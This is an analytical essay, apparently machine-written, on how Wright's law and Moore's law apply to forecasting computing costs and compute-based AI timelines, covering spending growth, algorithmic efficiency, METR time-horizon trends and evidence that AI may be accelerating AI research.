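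The wartime setting does not completely remove reverse causation. The army could still order a cheaper aircraft in place of a similar one, and a firm that performed well could expect more contracts. The researchers reply that the army needed a mix of weapons that couldn't replace one another, and that most manufacturers were already working near capacity.

The result is harder to apply to peacetime. Wartime factories mostly made fixed designs, whereas solar modules and computer chips are redesigned repeatedly. Contractors also had limited incentives to cut costs, because the government renegotiated prices afterward. And the effect of experience varied widely between products, so an average from the 1940s is a poor guide to how much a subsidy would cut the cost of a particular technology today.

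### Progress without production, and progress that speeds up

Wright's law fits poorly when technologies improve before anyone sells them. In 2015 Jeffrey Funk and Christopher Magee published *Rapid Improvements with No Commercial Production*, a study of 13 science-based technologies. Funk later attributed most of the rapid gains to new materials that make better use of physical effects, in *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?* (Issues in Science and Technology). Cumulative production can't explain such gains if it is close to zero. But the gains don't rule out learning once production begins, and nearly all cost forecasts are for products already on the market.

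Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2016), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, compared time with measures of effort. According to the 2017 retest paper, they found that costs kept falling exponentially even in fields where effort did not grow exponentially. This could favour Moore's law, since the two laws disagree in those fields. However, they measured effort by the number of patents filed each year. Patents are a loose proxy for production, so the finding is stronger evidence against a link between progress and inventive effort than against Wright's law.

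Information technology poses the opposite problem, this time for Moore's law, because its progress has sped up over the past century. Wright's law could account for this if production growth also sped up, because the fall in log cost each year is w times the growth of log cumulative production. But *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* has no production data to test this. Its series also span several technologies, such as punch cards, magnetic tape and optical disks, and it is not obvious what to count as a unit.

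It is also unclear how progress sped up. The paper's main curve reaches infinite performance at a finite date, which is physically impossible, so it must eventually fail. Two exponentials joined at a single break scored slightly better on five of the six series, even after a penalty for extra parameters. The differences were too small to choose between the curves, and their extrapolations diverge widely. All of these results come from fits to past data, and the paper calls such fits unreliable for prediction. The speed-up therefore provides little support for Wright's law.

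### Forecasting production

A forecaster who uses Wright's law also needs a production forecast. If they assume that production will keep growing exponentially, they gain nothing over Moore's law, because by Sahal's identity the two laws then give the same forecast. In the retest paper, this assumption gives a yearly fall in log cost of 0.1209 for solar modules, compared with 0.1213 from the time trend.

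A more realistic assumption is that growth follows an S-curve, which rises slowly at first, then rapidly, then levels off. The ceiling is difficult to estimate before growth has slowed. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) shows that standard fitting methods tend to put the ceiling too low, even when 30% of the curve is already visible.

Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) offer an alternative forecasting method in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*. They collected growth records for 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found that the curves have remarkably similar shapes, which are lopsided, unlike the symmetrical logistic curve that forecasters often use. Their method combines this common shape with early data on a new technology. In hindcasts, its central forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the actual values,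 even when made decades ahead, when the technology had reached only 5% of its ceiling.

The range for solar is wider. Wagenvoort and colleagues forecast that solar will supply about 85 petawatt-hours a year by 2050, with a 90% range of 18 to 290. If cumulative production varies in proportion, that sixteenfold range corresponds to roughly a threefold range in module cost, given solar's exponent of 0.38.

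The shocks in Wright's law add much more uncertainty to a forecast than not knowing future production does. With the retest's estimates for solar, the top of the 90% range for a 24-year forecast is about thirty times the bottom, even if future production is known exactly. Adding the uncertainty about production raises that ratio to a little under forty.

That holds only if solar follows the usual curve. All 120 technologies grew to maturity, but a forecaster can't be sure that a technology at 5% of its supposed ceiling will do the same.

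## What the studies imply for compute trends and AI timelines

A compute-based timeline predicts when AI will reach a given ability by estimating when developers will have enough computing power to train a model with that ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that training compute (the number of calculations used to train a model) has grown about fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020. Falling computing costs explain only part of that growth, and the studies of Moore's law and Wright's law examined nothing similar to the rest.

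### The parts of a compute-based timeline

To forecast when AI will gain a particular ability, a forecaster needs the price of computing, developers' spending, the efficiency of training algorithms, and the amount of compute that would be enough for that ability. Spending divided by price gives the compute a developer can buy. Multiplying this by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute, so halving the calculations an algorithm needs for the same result doubles effective compute. The forecast date is when effective compute reaches the required amount.

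Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year, "six times faster than compute". They must be comparing logarithmic rates, because they put the rate for lithium batteries at one-eighteenth of the AI rate, and dividing 13 by 18 would mean that batteries were getting more expensive. On that reading, computing gets about 35% cheaper each year, close to the 39% that Farmer and Lafond found for transistors.

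Compute spending has grown much faster. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The cost studies offer no evidence about how long investors and customers will keep paying for this growth.

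*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 2-fold to 37-fold. Over three years, that interval compounds to a range from 7-fold to about 50,000-fold.

The table combines these figures, using OpenAI's rate for spending. The shares are shares of logarithmic growth.

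| Part | Growth per year | Approximate share of growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | 3-fold | 40% |
| Computing per dollar | 1.5-fold | 15% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3.5-fold | 45% |
| All three | 16-fold | 100% |

This estimate is rough, partly because the spending covers running models as well as training them. But it suggests that Moore's law and Wright's law apply to only about 15% of the growth that anyone making an AI timeline has to forecast.

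The price of reaching a benchmark score may match the studies better in one respect, since the product's function stays fixed. But the detailed record covers about three years, and Nagy and colleagues required at least ten. The decline also isn't steady: Roodman and Bye find that the price of a new level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, and only 4.7-fold a year two years later.

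The required compute is the hardest part to estimate. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to estimate how much effective compute an "Automated Coder" would need, meaning an AI so good that a leading developer would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The group's model originally relied on the task time horizon from METR, which evaluates AI models. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. A few months earlier, Kokotajlo had cut his estimate from three years of work to one, at 80% success, because a new model impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Past forecast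 errors for products such as beer and aluminium can't be used to estimate how wrong such a judgment might be.

### From compute gaps to dates

Suppose an ability requires 1,000 times as much compute as the largest training run so far. If training compute grows fourfold a year, developers will reach that amount in ln(1000)/ln(4) = 5.0 years. At 2.5-fold a year, they will need 7.5 years. If the forecaster has underestimated the required compute tenfold, it will take another 1.7 years at the faster rate or 2.5 at the slower one.

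Errors in forecasting the price of computing matter less. If AI chips are as volatile as transistors, Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a one-standard-deviation error of a factor of 2.1 over five years. With compute growing fourfold a year, an error of that size would shift the forecast date by about half a year. An error range for an AI timeline based only on this formula would therefore be far too narrow.

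The two growth rates in the example are realistic. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI, while the computing power of all AI chips sold has been growing 2.5-fold a year. A few companies can outgrow the chip industry only by taking a larger share of its output. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page. If their compute grew fourfold a year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, they would be using all of it after about three years. Their compute could then grow no faster than the total, and the thousandfold rise would take about six years instead of five. A developer could postpone this limit for its largest model by giving that model a larger share of its compute.

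### Slower growth in chip output

The two laws also have different implications for prices when growth in chip output slows. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Under Moore's law, this slowdown has no effect on prices. Under Wright's law, the yearly fall in log price is proportional to the growth of log cumulative production. With steady 2.5-fold growth, log price would therefore eventually fall about half as fast as with steady sixfold growth, since ln(2.5)/ln(6) = 0.51. For example, a 35% yearly fall in the price of computing at the old growth rate would become a 20% fall at the new one.

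The slower price decline has a modest effect on compute growth because most of that growth comes from spending. If spending triples each year, compute grows 3.7-fold a year instead of 4.6-fold, and a thousandfold rise takes 5.2 years instead of 4.5. A tenfold error in the estimate of required compute would shift the timeline by more than twice as much.

Even this probably overstates the disagreement. Sixfold growth lasted only about a year, and cumulative production smooths out surges. If output had previously grown 2.3-fold a year, a sixfold jump in one year would have raised cumulative production only 4.4-fold. Whether growth has slowed also depends on the baseline. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, and by that standard 2.5-fold growth is not a slowdown. Wright's law would therefore predict that prices keep falling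 much as before if it were fitted to the years since 2019, but that the decline slows sharply if it were fitted to the boom alone.

The answer also depends on what counts as a unit of production. Epoch AI measures a chip by its peak 8-bit operations per second, relative to Nvidia's H100. But operations per second are a poor guide to how well a chip runs AI agents. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that is 60% more growth from the same chips.

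Measuring production in operations can make data fit Wright's law even if making more chips doesn't lower the price. Suppose a factory makes the same number of chips every year at the same price, but each year's chips perform 50% more operations than the last. Its cumulative production of operations will eventually grow 50% a year, while the price per operation falls by a third each year. This gives a Wright exponent of 1, meaning that the price halves with each doubling of cumulative production. But the factory never increased its annual output of chips, and building a second factory might not lower the price.

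### What happens if compute growth slows

Whitfill and colleagues worked out how a slowdown in compute would affect METR's time horizon. They start from two equations:

Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

Here Y is the time horizon at 50% success, C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute researchers use for experiments. F can be any smooth function. The second equation assumes that experiments improve algorithms but further improvements may get harder to find.

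The first equation implies that the growth rate of Y is γ times the sum of the growth rates of C and A, where γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more effective compute. In the second equation, A can grow steadily only if the growth in experiments exactly offsets the growing difficulty, so its growth rate settles at λ/β times that of E. If training and experiments each take a constant share of research compute, both grow at the same rate g as the total:

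growth rate of Y = γ(1 + λ/β) × g

Time horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ was constant, which makes F a power law. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

This last step is close to Sahal's identity, although Whitfill and colleagues cite neither Nagy and colleagues nor Farmer and Lafond. The power law alone therefore doesn't show that compute drives the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues' causal claim comes from the two equations they assumed.

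Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families of language models allow a test that most users of experience curves lack, one that separates compute from time. Within each family, the developer trained models of different sizes with the same algorithms, so differences in ability should reflect compute rather than the passing of time. Lafond and colleagues used wartime orders for a similar purpose. The log of time horizon rose nearly linearly with the log of training compute, and a single slope for all 30 data points gave an R² of 0.906. Correcting for how efficiently the developers had divided compute between model size and data raised this to 0.949.

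Two model families are a small sample, and Whitfill and colleagues don't call the result decisive. They inferred the Qwen time horizons from other benchmarks and measured the Llama ones less carefully than METR usually does. More importantly, the test concerns only γ, so it can't show that algorithmic progress would slow along with compute. Slower algorithmic progress accounts for nearly half of the predicted slowdown, given the λ/β value of about 0.95 that they cite. If algorithms kept improving at their old pace, halving the growth of compute would slow the time horizon's growth by only about a quarter.

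Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. In this forecast, AI completes one-month tasks at 50% success in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. The delays also depend heavily on the shape of F. A curve with diminishing returns fits the Llama and Qwen data only slightly better (R² = 0.972), but it lengthens the delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven.

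METR's measurements in 2026 show faster progress than the trend this forecast started from. Whitfill and colleagues used a doubling time of seven months. Kokotajlo and colleagues, after adding METR's results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, put it at 4 to 4.5 months. If the old trend would have reached one-month tasks in mid-2029, six doublings remained at the start of 2026. At the faster pace, these would take until early 2028, about when the slowdown was due to begin.

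This raises a problem for strict proportionality, though it doesn't refute the model's prediction about a slowdown, because the slowdown hasn't happened. The time horizon now grows six- to eightfold a year, up from 3.3-fold. At OpenAI, compute and time horizon had been growing at nearly the same rate, so if they were strictly proportional, compute should now be growing six- to eightfold too. Epoch AI estimates that it is growing only fourfold. New training methods are a plausible reason for the gap. Epoch AI found that three of four capability measures accelerated when developers began training models to reason at length. The exception was a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

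Progress on real work may be slower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or about 20 months even at the fastest doubling time.

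### What happens if AI speeds up AI research

Whitfill and colleagues deliberately exclude from their model a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve algorithms so quickly that progress accelerates without more compute. They assume that experiments need compute more than they need researchers, so extra AI researchers wouldn't help much. If that assumption is wrong, the trend could rise faster even while chip output slows.

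OpenAI's pretraining loss shows some kind of break in its trend. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward. At the new rate, the loss falls as much in about seven weeks as it used to in a year.

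It is less clear that AI researchers caused this. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated research at once. If so, much of the acceleration is catching up and should fade. The loss also leaves out what models later learn through reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Two broader capability indexes show no matching break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). To explain the gap, METR researchers hypothesize that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs.

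*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence. It reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI alone has sped up progress 1.7-fold. They all now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

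Outsiders can't check much of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers a simpler interpretation, that Anthropic may have adopted the same training methods as OpenAI, only later. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared and AI agents were too weak to help much with research, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. This is a good reason to doubt that AI explains the whole acceleration, although similar jumps can have different causes.

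The forecasts for 2027 also extrapolate from very short records. Lifland and colleagues' simple methods give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, depending on what they extend and how. In February 2026, a model by Thomas Kwa in METR's *Notes* put 99% automation of AI research in about 2032.

### Whether past errors cover such a break

Farmer and Lafond's error ranges make some allowance for changes of trend, because the data on their 53 technologies include several. If a technology with the drift and volatility of transistors began to improve 1.7 times as fast, a rough calculation puts its cost after three years at 1.9 standard deviations below the median forecast, which has about a 3% chance under the formula. After five years, the gap would be 2.3 standard deviations, with a chance of about 1%. The error ranges can therefore cover a brief acceleration of this size, but a lasting one soon falls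 outside any reasonable range. A sevenfold acceleration would put the cost 12 standard deviations below the median forecast within a year. Pretraining loss isn't a cost, so this last figure doesn't measure the odds of what happened at OpenAI, but it does show that the formula makes a break on that scale extremely unlikely.

The older technologies included some feedback. Engineers have long used computers to design better chips, and the transistor trend still stayed close to exponential. But people did most of the research. None of the 53 technologies could take over the work of improving itself, so we can't use their forecast errors to estimate how likely that is or how fast costs would then fall. If anything, the pooled errors show that costs fell slightly less than forecast at long horizons.

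The obvious alternative is to model the feedback directly, as the AI Futures Project had already done. Less than three months before METR's assessment, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November 2026.
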